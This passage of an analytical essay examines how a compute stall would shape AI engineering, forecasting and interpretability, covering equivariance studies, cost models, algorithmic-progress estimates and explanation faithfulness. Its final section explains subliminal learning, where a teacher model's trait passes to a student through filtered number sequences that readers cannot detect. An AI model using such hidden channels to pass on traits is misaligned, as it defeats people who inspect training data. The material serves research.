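*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) explains the trade-off with a small simulation. An outcome depends on 10 factors out of a possible 1,000, plus noise, and a model has to estimate how much each factor matters. An "oracle" model includes only the correct 10 factors, while a flexible model includes all 1,000. A regularized model, which the paper uses as a stand-in for a neural network, also includes all 1,000 but incurs a penalty for each factor it uses, so it ignores most of them.

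The last column below multiplies the two before it, a rough guide to the cost of training.

| Model | Factors | Observations for equal accuracy | Factors × observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 10 | 15 | 150 |
| Regularized | 1,000 | 175 | 175,000 |
| Flexible | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,500,000 |

The penalty removes most of the need for extra data but much less of the extra computation, because the program still has to process every factor. By this count, the regularized model needs 12 times as many observations as the oracle and more than 1,000 times as much computation.

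Real experts seldom identify every relevant factor correctly. Thompson and colleagues also tested an "expert" model with nine correct factors and one wrong one. It learns quickly from a little data but then stops improving, and the regularized model overtakes it. If the 10 factors matter equally, a model that lacks one of them leaves a tenth of the variation unexplained, however much data it gets. This is a simple statistical explanation for the early gains and later plateau in Sutton's history.

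AlphaFold 2 left out a factor of this kind. It predicted one chain at a time, and Jumper and colleagues found it much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with other, different chains. It also relied on related sequences, which is a similar weakness because some proteins have few known relatives. According to Wang and colleagues, systems that use language models tend to do better on these proteins.

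The simulation is only an analogy, because a neural network is not a weighted sum of 1,000 known factors. It also represents knowledge as a list that is either right or wrong. Equivariance is a safer kind of knowledge, because it rules out only predictions that don't rotate with the molecule, and all of those are wrong.

### Does symmetry still help with more computation?

If symmetry only made up for missing data, its value should disappear once data are plentiful. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested this on simulated collisions. Each scene contains 3 to 10 rigid objects that fall and bump into one another. A network sees their surfaces at two moments and predicts where they will be at a third. The researchers compared an ordinary transformer with one whose calculations respect rotations, translations and reflections, at training budgets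 of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. With fresh data throughout, the lowest losses for a budget of C FLOPs followed these laws:

L_plain = 1.03 / C^0.268

L_equivariant = 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant network had about half the loss at every budget. The plain transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss, according to the first law, so building in the symmetry gave a compute-equivalent gain of around 13. That is far more than Muon or a mixture of experts gives language models, though this task was chosen for its exact symmetry.

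The laws imply that the advantage shrinks slightly with scale, from a factor of 2.3 in loss at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest. Extrapolated, the laws cross at around 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred million times the largest budget in the study. But the exponents are uncertain enough that the advantage may not be shrinking at all.

The gain may also be much smaller in practice. Brehmer and colleagues counted FLOPs, but models with equal FLOP counts differed by up to a factor of ten in training time. The equivariant network was one of the slow ones, because it does many small operations that leave a GPU partly idle. A tenfold slowdown would reduce a 13-fold gain to 1.3-fold. Better kernels might recover the lost speed, so the value of knowledge engineering here depends on efficiency engineering.

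The researchers fixed the compute budget at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and reduced the number of distinct training examples. The plain transformer fell far behind the equivariant network, but it caught up when it trained on randomly rotated copies over thousands of passes through the data. When all the data were fresh, rotated copies made no difference and the equivariant network kept its lead.

These models were tiny. The best plain transformer for 10¹⁸ FLOPs has about a million parameters by the fitted laws, and the best equivariant one has about 90,000. Both also moved every object as a rigid body, and this built-in physics improved accuracy substantially. Designs made specifically for collisions did better than either.

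An earlier study, *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), found that a network's size, data or training recipe can matter more than its architecture for how well it respects a symmetry. This is a reason to doubt the value of building symmetry in.

### Models of atomic forces

Chemists face the same choice when they train networks to predict the force on each atom in a molecule, which lets them simulate how the molecule moves. If the molecule turns, the forces must turn with it. They must also conserve energy, or a simulated molecule can heat up without any energy being added.

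A network can guarantee both by predicting a single number, the energy E, and computing the forces from how E changes as each atom moves: F = −∇E. If E does not depend on which way the molecule faces, the forces rotate with the molecule, even if the network's inner workings are not equivariant. Calculating forces from E takes extra computation. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Orb-v3, which skips this step and has no built-in equivariance, can match equivariant networks on some properties with less computation. But forces predicted directly may not conserve energy, which can make long simulations unstable. The paper recommends energy-based models where physical consistency matters most.

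*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes a compromise. The network is an ordinary transformer, but part of its training score depends on whether its internal numbers change consistently when the molecule rotates. As models and datasets grew, this worked better than training on rotated copies. Designing the score takes as much knowledge of the symmetry as building it into the network, but the score guides the network without restricting what it can compute.

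That freedom is useful when the symmetry is incomplete. In Brehmer's collisions, gravity pulls in one direction, so the physics is symmetric only if gravity rotates with the objects. The researchers therefore supplied the direction of gravity as an input. Without this input, their equivariant network could not have learned which way things fall.

### When built-in knowledge paid

Whether the built-in knowledge is exact seems to matter most. Rotational symmetry holds for every protein, so it cannot cause the plateau that Thompson and colleagues describe. The amino-acid frames were accurate for proteins but became an obstacle once the task included drugs. Similarly, the developers of the chess program Stockfish deleted the hand-written values of pieces and pawns, which were approximations, but kept the rules for legal moves.

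However, a programmer who knows a symmetry exactly can either build it into the network or teach it through rotated training examples, which are correct and take almost no effort to make. AlphaFold 3 and SimpleFold were trained on such examples. Building the symmetry into the network is worthwhile mainly when doing so still saves computation on real hardware.

The shortage of measurements explains why AlphaFold 2 needed so much help and why later systems need less. Biohub's atlas alone now has 1.1 billion predicted structures, although these contain errors from the models that predicted them. Human experts have kept their advantage for longer where measurements are still scarce. On ten RNA structures from the 2022 CASP contest, AlphaFold 3 beat the best fully automatic entry but not the best entry with help from human experts, though ten structures are too few to prove much.

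The physics of proteins also does not change, so the work AlphaFold 2's designers put into triangles and rotations stayed useful. The model trained on structures released by April 2018, and its median error was still only 1.46 ångströms on later structures without a close match in the training data. People who write rules for detecting fraud or spam, by contrast, have to revise them whenever fraudsters or spammers change tactics.

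## Which engineering a stall would reward, and what that does to forecasts

Written knowledge costs money to maintain, and this upkeep matters more as computation gets cheaper. A simple cost model shows how upkeep, falling computing costs and the number of subjects determine which kind of engineering pays.

### A cost model

All the numbers here are invented. An organisation uses AI in 100 subjects, from tax law to crop disease, and spends $1 million a year on computation for each. For $10 million, its engineers can improve the general learner enough to halve every bill. That saves $50 million a year, so the work pays for itself in about ten weeks.

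For $2 million, experts can instead build a special system for one subject that does the same job with a twentieth of the computation. It saves $950,000 a year, but keeping its rules up to date costs $300,000, which leaves $650,000. Whether the system ever pays for itself depends on what else happens to the bill:

| The subject's computing bill | Yearly saving after upkeep | Time to pay back $2 million |
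|---|---|---|
| Stays at $1 million | $650,000 | 3.1 years |
| Halves first, through efficiency work | $175,000 | 11.4 years |
| Falls by a third every year | $650,000, $338,000, $128,000, then a loss | Never |
| Falls threefold every year | $650,000, $17,000, then a loss | Never |

The third row shows roughly what happens if hardware improves by 49% a year, the recent rate, and nothing else changes. In a hardware stall, the experts would get their money back in three years instead of never, but only if efficiency engineering stopped too. The last row uses the threefold yearly fall in open-model prices that remains after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. If that fall continued through a stall, the expert system would recover only $667,000 before upkeep cost more than it saved.

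The general improvement earns the higher yearly return per dollar because it applies to so many subjects. If it applied to only one, it would take 20 years to recover its cost. The two kinds of work would earn the same return if it applied to six or seven.

The model leaves out two things that favour written knowledge. First, people may use more computation as it gets cheaper. If that keeps the bill at $1 million, the expert system still saves $650,000 a year. Second, a general learner may not be able to do the job at all. AlphaFold 2's designers had too few measured protein structures to train a general learner, and a lower computing bill would not have given them more.

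### What AI-written code does to the costs

AI systems that write code can lower the cost of both kinds of engineering. One example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Its user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed solution. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, the system then repeats a loop:

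1. A language model takes some of the better programs found so far and alters them.
2. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
3. The best ones become the starting material for the next round.

Much of AlphaEvolve's early work was efficiency engineering. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made one kernel used to train the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. That implies the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. The system also sped up a FlashAttention implementation by up to 32.5% and reduced kernel tuning from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

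Later results include both kinds of work. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the payments company Klarna used the AlphaEvolve system to double the training speed of a large transformer, and the logistics company FM Logistic used it to find delivery routes 10.4% more efficient. The routing method isn't strictly knowledge engineering, because a program wrote it, but it is as specific to its subject as rules written by people. The figures are Google DeepMind's own and leave out failed attempts.

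Suppose AI cut all the engineering costs in the model tenfold. The expert system would then cost $200,000 to build and $30,000 a year to maintain, and it would pay for itself in about three months even if the bill fell threefold a year. The general improvement would still be the better investment, paying for itself in about a week, but the organisation could afford both. Cheap programming might therefore help subject-specific systems more than a hardware stall would.

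However, AI may not reduce the work of efficiency engineering and knowledge engineering equally. An evaluator for a kernel only has to time it and compare its output with the old kernel's. An evaluator for medical rules needs patients with known diagnoses, or doctors willing to judge the answers. Google DeepMind says that most of its experiments on more than 50 mathematical problems took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Even if AI makes code easy to write, people may still spend a long time working out what it should achieve.

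### Ceilings on optimization

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that optimizations for a particular chip and training setup can only raise efficiency so far. He guesses that they might make a careless first version 20 times as efficient, but a version that already has the easy improvements only about three times as efficient. He doesn't believe they could keep multiplying efficiency by 10 every two years, which would make it 1,000 times as high after six.

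One reply to an earlier draft, which an AI model had largely written, lists the share of peak chip speed that large training runs achieved:

| Training run | Year | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 39% |

The commenter cited these figures against the factor of 20, and they suggest that it is too high for well-run projects, because an engineer who starts at 39% can gain at most a factor of 2.6 by keeping the chips busier. But the figures also support the idea of a ceiling.

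Method changes have no such obvious limit. Byrnes first estimated their total effect since 2018 at a factor of three to five, excluding the transformer and a correction to the balance between model size and data. He raised this to about ten, or 30% a year, after commenters pointed to newer methods such as Muon and DeepSeek's form of attention. He still expects researchers to get close to the limits of any one approach quickly, unless they switch to another.

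If optimization reached its ceiling, it would stop lowering computing bills, which should help knowledge engineering. But the earlier savings would remain. In the cost model, the expert system covers its upkeep only if the subject's computing bill is above about $316,000. If efficiency work had already cut every bill tenfold, only subjects that started with bills above about $3.2 million would meet that threshold. Experts would then find profitable work mainly in a few expensive subjects, preferably ones whose rules rarely change. Their systems can also plateau, as the expert model did in the simulation of 1,000 factors.

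### Measuring a gain that changes with scale

A forecast for a stall depends on how much of the past improvement in methods would have happened without more computing power. Researchers use the compute-equivalent gain to study this, and Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function of scale. The gain of a new method over an old one is f(C) if these two runs perform equally well:

- the old method with C FLOPs
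- the new method with C / f(C) FLOPs

If f is 5 at a compute budget C of 10²⁰ FLOPs, the new method needs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to match the old one. An improvement is scale-dependent if f changes with C. The scale-dependent improvements that matter most here help more in larger runs.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho and colleagues, estimated a much larger gain, with better methods cutting the computation needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, varying one component at a time and measuring how much more computation the worse version needed.

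| Newer choice | What it changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | The simple function between layers | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding | How the network represents word order | 1.44 |
| Normalizing before each step, not after | When the network rescales its numbers | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | How training adjusts the parameters | 1.67 |
| Cosine schedule | How the size of the adjustments shrinks | under 1.05 |

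Multiplying such figures exaggerates the total. When the researchers undid four changes at once, the network needed only 1.33 times as much computation, not the 3.55 times that the separate measurements implied. Their explanation is that the parts of a modern transformer suit one another, so an old part does more harm in a new design than it did in the old one.

### Two changes behind most of the gain

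The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and fitted these laws, where L is the loss and 1.9 is the part they assume no model can remove:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

The transformer's loss falls faster as computation grows, so its advantage over the LSTM widens. According to these laws, each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation nearly doubles the gain. The researchers found a gain of 7.9 at a fairly poor loss and 29 at a better one. They extrapolated a gain of about 77 for the amounts of computation typical in 2017.

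The other large change concerned how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more data. An influential 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had favoured bigger models. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should grow about equally, a rule named Chinchilla after the model they trained with it. For a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use give these results:

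| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Loss above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.53 |
| Chinchilla | 6 billion | 370 billion | 0.43 |

A run following the Chinchilla rule could reach the first loss with 3.7 times less computation. The two rules give much more similar results at small budgets.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the same 2023-sized budget, replacing the LSTM produced a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla rule a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they counted a gain of about 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360-fold. The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

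This estimate depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling tests had 29 million parameters, so its training took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, about 1/65,000 of the compute budget in the estimate. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, although the two large changes would still account for most of it. Researchers have spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling transformers, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The tests left out better data and everything invented after 2023.

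If the estimate is roughly right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas came from a few old ones whose benefit grew with computation. That benefit would keep growing through a price stall as long as spending kept rising, but not if total computation went flat. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, methods may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the converse point that restricting research on algorithms would probably do little to limit algorithmic progress while computing power kept growing.

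### How fast methods improve

Other estimates of progress differ widely, partly because they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability, and then compares models from the same family to separate the effect of computation from that of better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that AI agents complete with a 50% success rate.

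The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It is based on the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation so far, and it includes improvements made after the main training run.

| Source | Period | Measure | Yearly fall in computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | since 2018 | Judgement, method changes only | about 1.3-fold |
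| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss, compared with an LSTM | about 2.1-fold |
| Ho | 2012–2023 | Loss | about 3-fold |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Time horizon | about 3.5-fold (1.9 to 37) |
| Ho and colleagues | to 2025 | Combined benchmarks | about 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Benchmarks, cheapest models | 16- to 60-fold |

The higher figures include gains that depend on continued growth elsewhere, such as those from distilling ever larger models into small ones. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models for this reason. Better data and training for reasoning also raise benchmark scores more than they lower loss. The lower figures are probably a better guide to a long stall in total computation, though they may miss recent improvements.

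The measured gain also depends on the baseline architecture. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose training computation grows 4.1-fold a year while their design stays the same. They calculate that the models' compute-equivalent gain grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at a factor of two relative to ordinary transformers. Byrnes reports that Anson Ho, who led the earlier study, mostly accepts this argument in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

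### How much computation new ideas need

A stall could also slow the discovery of new methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computation behind each from the paper that introduced it. About half would have been possible under a cap of either the computation used to train GPT-2 or eight H100s. Nine needed almost no computation, because they produced the same results more efficiently and required no full training runs.

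Among the innovations that did need substantial computation, the amount they used grew 2.53-fold a year. Price-performance was rising about 1.3-fold a year by the estimate Barnett cites, so most of the growth came from bigger budgets. If the trend continues, the median innovation in this group will need 10²⁴ FLOPs by 2028. But the trend may partly reflect researchers using whatever computation they have. Barnett points out that if computation were scarce, they would run smaller experiments, stop failing ones sooner and look for ideas that need less computation to test.

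Josephson gives a reason for less optimism in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, arguing that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computation to find and confirm. Barnett's count treats every innovation equally, so half of the innovations could account for much less than half of the progress.

The transformer doesn't fit either view neatly. By Barnett's estimate, the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs on a machine roughly a hundredth as fast as eight H100s. The most valuable scale-dependent improvement therefore took little computation to invent. Measuring how much it gained from scale took many larger runs, and so did correcting Kaplan's rule. Barnett's figures exclude failed experiments and most of this follow-up work. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a future method might look worse than its rivals in small tests, so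 researchers without much computation could discard it.

### Forecasting time horizons when computation slows

METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while AI companies' computation also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill and colleagues built a model of how the two are connected. It starts from two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the training computation, and E is the computation for research experiments. A measures how efficient the methods are, so A · C is the effective computation behind a model. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes research, where λ determines how strongly additional experiments speed up progress and β determines how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve.

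Let g stand for a growth rate, so that g_C is the growth rate of C. The argument then has three steps:

1. If 1% more effective computation lengthens the horizon by ε%, then g_Y = ε · (g_C + g_A).
2. Dividing the second equation by A gives g_A ∝ E^λ / A^β. If the top grows faster than the bottom, research speeds up until the bottom catches up, and the reverse also holds. It settles where β · g_A = λ · g_E, or g_A = (λ/β) · g_E.
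3. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total computation, both grow at the same rate g, so g_Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · g.

Because Y and total computation both grew at constant rates, ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computation, so halving the growth rate of computation would halve the horizon's. The paper estimates ε at about 0.45 and λ/β at about 0.95. With computation growing 4.1-fold a year, these estimates imply that the horizon doubles every 6.7 months, which is close to what METR measured.

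The researchers tested the claim about ε on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family use the same methods but different amounts of computation. On a logarithmic plot, the horizon should rise with computation in a straight line. One slope for all the data explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, or 95% after a correction for how each model divided its budget between parameters and data. But the line flattened somewhat at the top. If this is real, a slowdown would cause longer delays than the main forecast shows.

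Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections from 2025, in which growth slows after about 2028. Agents would then reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If the agents had to succeed 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years.

### An example with a price stall

The same model can separate the effects of chip prices and spending. Suppose computation grows 4.1-fold a year and price-performance 1.3-fold, so spending grows 4.1 / 1.3, or 3.15-fold. Suppose also that the horizon doubles every four months, near the recent pace that Ho and colleagues infer from benchmarks. For any other growth factor G, the model gives:

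doubling time = 4 months × ln(4.1) / ln(G)

| Case | Yearly growth of computation | Doubling time | Time to a 16-fold longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.1-fold | 4.0 months | 16 months |
| Price stall only | 3.15-fold | 4.9 months | 20 months |
| Spending growth slows to 1.5-fold | 1.95-fold | 8.5 months | 34 months |
| Both | 1.5-fold | 13.9 months | 56 months |
| Total computation flat | None | No growth | Never |

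A price stall hardly matters while companies triple their spending every year. It matters much more once spending slows, because cheaper chips then supply a larger share of the growth. The result also depends on which estimate of price-performance growth is right. If the rate is 49% a year instead of 30%, a price stall alone raises the doubling time to 5.6 months.

The four-month starting point is a problem for the theory. Ho and colleagues found that the rate at which leading models' abilities grew nearly doubled in 2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Unless the growth rate of computation also nearly doubled, the two rates were not proportional during that period. The new method may have brought a one-time gain, after which the pace could return to the older one. If the doubling time starts at seven months,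 the price stall would lengthen it to 8.6 months, and the stall combined with slower spending would lengthen it to 24 months.

### If AI systems do the research

The last row of the table depends on the model's assumption that only computation for experiments drives research, which many people dispute. AI systems might instead do the research themselves, improve the methods that make AI better at research, and so speed up progress without new chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion or a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model rules it out.

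They do work out what happens when research also depends on labour, L:

g_A = (λ/β) · ((1 − α) · g_E + α · g_L)

α is the weight of labour, which they put at about 0.67 for OpenAI. If the company's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computation slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This answers the objection only for human researchers, whose numbers don't depend on how good the software is.

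The same equation gives a rough test of whether AI researchers would make progress speed up. Suppose total computation is flat, and that doubling the efficiency of the methods lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Each 1% gain in efficiency then leads to a further gain of 0.95 × 0.67, or 0.64%. Because this is below 1%, progress would continue but gradually slow. For it to speed up, each doubling of efficiency would have to roughly triple effective research labour, which is possible if the AI researchers also become more skilled. The 0.64 is the product of two uncertain estimates, so it can't settle whether progress would speed up.

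Some evidence suggests that AI already adds labour. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But writing more code is only part of research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, AI agents mostly tuned settings, even when they had plenty of computation. A stall would show whether they could find new methods with only small experiments to learn from.

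### Counting the same gain twice

Forecasters often multiply the growth of computation by the growth of efficiency, which counts some progress twice if the two overlap. Byrnes suspects that double counting accounts for part of the figure given by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who claimed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

In one of Byrnes's examples, a company uses 60% of its chips' peak speed. It buys more chips, and the extra communication lowers this to 40%. Engineers then restore it to 60%, which makes training 1.5 times as fast. But a forecaster who has already counted the new chips at 60% would count this gain twice by adding another factor of 1.5. The same double counting arises with four-bit training on new chips.

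Scale-dependent improvements cause a less obvious overlap. In the series of unchanged transformers described above, computation grows 4.1-fold a year and the gain over LSTMs grows 1.63-fold. Multiplying them gives 6.7-fold growth in effective computation, which is correct when starting from an LSTM. But someone who starts from today's transformers and uses a scaling law fitted to them should count only the 4.1-fold growth in computation, because the law already includes the transformer's growing advantage.

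This mistake matters most in forecasts of a stall. A forecaster who treats the 63% as independent of computation would expect it to continue after total computation stopped growing, but an unchanged design would then not improve at all. The opposite mistake is to assume that all progress in methods depends on growing computation. Contestants in the speedrun cut the work needed on fixed hardware, although many of their ideas came from researchers with more hardware. Forecasters would estimate progress during a stall better by measuring how much new methods improve on current ones at a constant budget.

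## Whether people can read the resulting systems

One argument is that a hardware stall would make AI systems easier to understand if it revived knowledge engineering, because people can read rules that other people wrote. If the stall rewarded efficiency engineering instead, AI systems would remain opaque networks with billions of parameters.

Both halves of this argument are too simple, partly because there are several ways to check a system. A hospital with a diagnostic program could trace an answer through the program's parts, ask the program to explain its answer, or run it on past patients whose diagnoses are known. Legibility concerns only the first. A program can do well in tests even if nobody knows what its parts mean, as Stockfish's network does. A program can also give a sensible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

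### What a readable rule leaves out

Stanford researchers developed MYCIN in the 1970s to diagnose infections and recommend antibiotics, using rules that physicians helped to write. A user could type WHY to see the rule the program was trying to apply. In one session, the program asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. By typing WHY repeatedly, the user learned that the answer would help settle whether the patient's immune system was suppressed, then whether the patient was taking steroids, and finally whether Rule 543, which links steroids to certain bacteria in meningitis, applied.

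MYCIN is therefore highly legible. But these explanations helped little when Clancey tried to teach medical students with them, as he describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. One of his examples is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under 8. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he recalls that in 1975 he knew what all the words in the rule meant but couldn't see why it was correct. The rule doesn't include the reason, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

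The omission matters when someone has to decide whether to break the rule. Suppose a six-year-old has a dangerous infection that only tetracycline would cure. Someone who has only the rule doesn't know that the harm it prevents is stained teeth, so they can't weigh that harm against the child's life.

Clancey found that physicians often had trouble supplying the missing reasons, even for rules they believed and followed. The numbers in the rules are also hard to interpret. Rule 543 gives *E. coli* a weight of 0.4, but such weights combine how likely a cause is with how important it is to consider when choosing a treatment.

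Even the order of the rules and their conditions can mislead a reader. One rule applies if the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic. Swapping the two conditions would not change the rule's logic, but MYCIN would then ask whether small children were alcoholics. The author put age first to prevent this, but the rule doesn't state that reason. The order of the rules has no medical basis. MYCIN tries rules in the order people entered them, so it asks about alcoholism before steroids if someone entered Rule 535 before Rule 543.

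A system's builders can add justifications, but this takes extra work. Clancey describes a program that explained 40 meningitis rules by relating each to a step in the course of an infection. For instance, alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs. Somebody had to write down these steps too, and each could be explained further, down to the chemistry. By 1993, Clancey had concluded that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on how its design fits the practices of the people who use it. A doctor may be satisfied to hear that tetracycline stains teeth, but a programmer may need to know much more.

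### What happens when rules accumulate

XCON, a program at Digital Equipment Corporation, worked out how to assemble the computers customers ordered. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university course page. Soloway (1987) reports in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year.

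That is about 12 changed rules per working day. Reading all 6,200 rules at one a minute would take 103 hours, or more than two and a half working weeks, and about 150 rules would change in that time. Rules also affect one another, and they form 19 million pairs. Soloway notes that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor to XCON in it.

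An engineer who found a mistake in XCON could still look for the rule behind it and correct that rule, which nobody can do with a network's parameters. But this advantage depends on upkeep. The yearly upkeep assumed in the cost model, 15% of the cost of building the system, may be too low for a subject that changes as fast as a computer maker's products.

### Kernels and shorter numbers

An exact kernel such as FlashAttention leaves a network's learned function unchanged, apart from rounding, so it makes the network no harder to understand. It does not store the table of attention weights, which researchers sometimes want to inspect, but they can recompute those weights from the queries and keys.

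Quantization changes a model's parameters, so the model might explain itself less well. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, tested this on six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using several ways of reducing weights to eight or four bits. The quality of the models' explanations fell by up to 4.4% on average, and their faithfulness by up to 3.9%. In a study with 48 people, ratings of the explanations' coherence and trustworthiness fell by up to 8.5%.

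An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In one test, researchers put examples in the prompt that bias the model toward a particular answer, and count an explanation as unfaithful if it doesn't reflect that bias. The table shows the percentage of faithful explanations on a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Model | Unquantized | Four-bit, bitsandbytes | Four-bit, GPTQ |
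|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.2 | 85.6 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.0 | 91.0 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.0 | 93.8 | 93.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.6 | 95.4 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.6 | 56.6 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0 | 83.4 | 83.4 |

Most of quantization's effects on faithfulness are small compared with the differences between models, but one combination loses more than half its faithful explanations. Yet for that same combination, a second measure, which compares the parts of the input that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation, improved from 0.82 to 0.90. Researchers evidently can't measure faithfulness well enough to settle how much quantization harms it. Using AI models as judges didn't help, because their ratings hardly matched people's.

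These results concern what models write about themselves. To look inside a model instead, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as a place or a tone of voice. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) applies an autoencoder made for the original model to versions with eight-bit to four-bit weights. According to the summary in *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), features degrade gradually, and most of those that don't survive are blurred rather than destroyed. Ordinary measures of how well the model predicts text can miss the damage completely.

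Quantization seems to degrade small models more than large ones. *Saying, Not Knowing* reports that some four-bit models with at most 4 billion parameters still use rare words correctly but can no longer define them. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that quantization caused no drastic changes and left the number of neurons that never respond to anything about the same. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) calls this kind of research preliminary and fragmented. So far, four-bit weights seem to make a model slightly harder to understand, and a researcher who has mapped the original model's features would have to recheck that map on the four-bit version.

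### Traits that pass through meaningless data

With distillation, people may not be able to tell what a student has learned even if they read all its training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed this with an experiment that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*:

1. An instruction tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
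2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining answers.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often named the teacher's favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but for only four animals with the open model Qwen2.5 7B. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that neither a human reader nor an AI judge finds much trace of the preference in such data.

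Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on teacher and student starting from the same parameters. Suppose that a model's choice of numbers depends on 2a and its liking for owls depends on 5a, where a is a single parameter. The teacher is this model with a raised by 0.1, which shifts its numbers by 0.2. A student that starts as the same model must also raise a by 0.1 to copy that shift, so its liking for owls rises by 0.5. In a model trained from a different random start, another parameter might control the numbers, and copying them would have no effect on its liking for owls.

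The same reasoning works for many parameters. Let δ be the small difference between the teacher's parameters and the student's, and let J describe how strongly each output depends on each parameter. The outputs then differ by about Jδ. If training minimizes the squared difference, a small step changes the student's parameters by

Δ = η JᵀJδ, so that δ · Δ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

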